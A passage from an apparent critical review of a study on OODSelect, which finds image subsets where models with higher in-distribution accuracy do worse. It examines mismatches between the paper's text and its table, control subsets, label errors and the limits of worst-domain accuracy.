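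Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. This is true for the chest X-rays and the comments. But for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of unusual models probably produces the negative figure. On either measure, PACS offers little evidence of a hidden failure.

The paper's text and its detailed table disagree in several places, and the table usually gives the weaker result:

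- The text puts the correlation for the 55,000 chest X-rays at −0.60, while the table has −0.46.
- The text describes the correlation on a 30% slice of Terra Incognita as notably negative. The table has −0.26 at 29% of the images and −0.12 at 33%, both of which count as weak by the paper's own threshold.
- On PACS, the text has the correlation reaching 0.01 at 60% of the images. In the table it does so at 750 images, or 19%.

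### What the controls rule out

A search over a huge number of possible subsets might find a negative correlation in almost any data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared their selections with random subsets of the same size and with the images that the most models misclassified. The table gives some of the results.

| Subset | Selected | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
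| 30,000 chest X-rays | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 images from camera L46 | −0.77 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| 500 slides from hospital 5 | −0.87 | 0.82 | −0.51 |
| 800 LabelMe photographs | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| 250 PACS sketches | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The random subsets show that taking fewer images does not by itself reverse the correlation. They do not test the effect of searching for a subset, because they were chosen at random.

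The most-misclassified images are a control for the possibility that the method simply selects difficult images. For the chest X-rays, their contrast with the selected images is convincing. For LabelMe, the difference between −0.33 and −0.23 is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so difficulty may explain most of that result. The paper's claim that the most-misclassified images always have a correlation near zero is also wrong for hospital 5, where the rank correlation is −0.63 for the misclassified slides and 0.33 for the selected ones. In many of the smallest subsets, the control has a correlation of exactly 0.00, probably because every model got every image wrong, which leaves no variation to measure.

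The negative correlation persisted in held-out models. It would have disappeared if the selection had relied only on accidental errors of the models used to make it. On the chest X-rays, it also persisted, though more weakly, when the researchers excluded whole families of architectures from the selection. This is good evidence that the selected images are consistently hard for models with high in-distribution accuracy.

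But both tests use the same images, and the held-out models learned from the same training data, so they are likely to make similar mistakes on those images whatever the cause. To show that this kind of case will recur, researchers would have to find the same pattern in new images from the same camera or hospital. They could also run the search on new images from the training domains. If it found equally large negative subsets there, the change of domain could not be the cause.

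Wrong labels can produce a negative correlation even when no model relies on a shortcut. In a task with two classes, a model that recognises the true class of 95% of images scores 5% on mislabelled ones, whereas a model that recognises 60% scores 40%. Teterwak and colleagues' filter for wrong labels removed 12.4% of VLCS, so wrong labels could affect the correlation on LabelMe, one of its domains.

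Results from vision-language models count against label errors as the main explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested such models without training them on these tasks, and their accuracies on the selected images rose with their in-distribution accuracies. The correlations ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Mislabelled images should have lowered the scores of the more accurate of these models too. The problem seems to lie in what models learn from the particular training domains, which could be a shortcut or a labelling convention. For example, the chest X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines, so a model that has learned the training hospitals' rules well would be marked wrong wherever the other hospital's rules differ.

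A small share of the images in a subset can make the correlation negative for the whole subset. Suppose all models correctly classify 9,000 of a subset's 10,000 images, and accuracy on the other 1,000 falls from 60% for the weakest model to 40% for the strongest. Accuracy on the whole subset then falls from 96% to 94%, and the correlation can still be −1. A negative correlation on 77% of the chest X-rays therefore does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients. Readers would need to know how far accuracy falls, as well as how consistently.

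Attempts to describe the selected images have had mixed results. At camera L46, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out resemble the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, the selection differs from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how often support devices appear. The researchers used language models to generate descriptions, which included "extreme weather conditions" for PACS sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS photographs. They acknowledge that this approach is not yet reliable.

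### The worst domain is also an average

Most methods score lowest on sketches in PACS and on LabelMe in VLCS, and camera L46 was the hardest for SHED. OODSelect therefore found its subsets inside the domains that determine worst-domain accuracy. That accuracy is itself a mean over all the images in a domain, so it can hide a failure in the same way as an average over domains.

A camera might have 800 daylight pictures and 200 infrared ones. Model A correctly classifies 70% of the daylight pictures and 60% of the infrared ones, while model B correctly classifies 80% and 40%. Model B therefore has the higher accuracy at this camera, 72% against 68%. If the camera is the worst domain for both models, a ranking by worst-domain accuracy puts model B first, although it misclassifies most of the infrared pictures. The chest-tube study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a real case in which weakness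 on untreated patients did not show in the overall score on a single test set.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released their subsets and want researchers to use the large ones as separate test sets. A score on such a subset should be reported with accuracy on the full domain, because the search favours images on which weak models do relatively well. At camera L46, some models score near or below chance on the selected images. Random guessing could therefore beat a useful classifier, as it did on worst-domain accuracy in ColoredMNIST.

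Groups that people define in advance, such as infrared pictures or patients without a chest tube, avoid this problem because they do not depend on any model's mistakes. But defining them requires information that many datasets lack. The Camelyon17 slides, for example, come with little metadata beyond the hospital, which makes it hard to say what the selected slides have in common.
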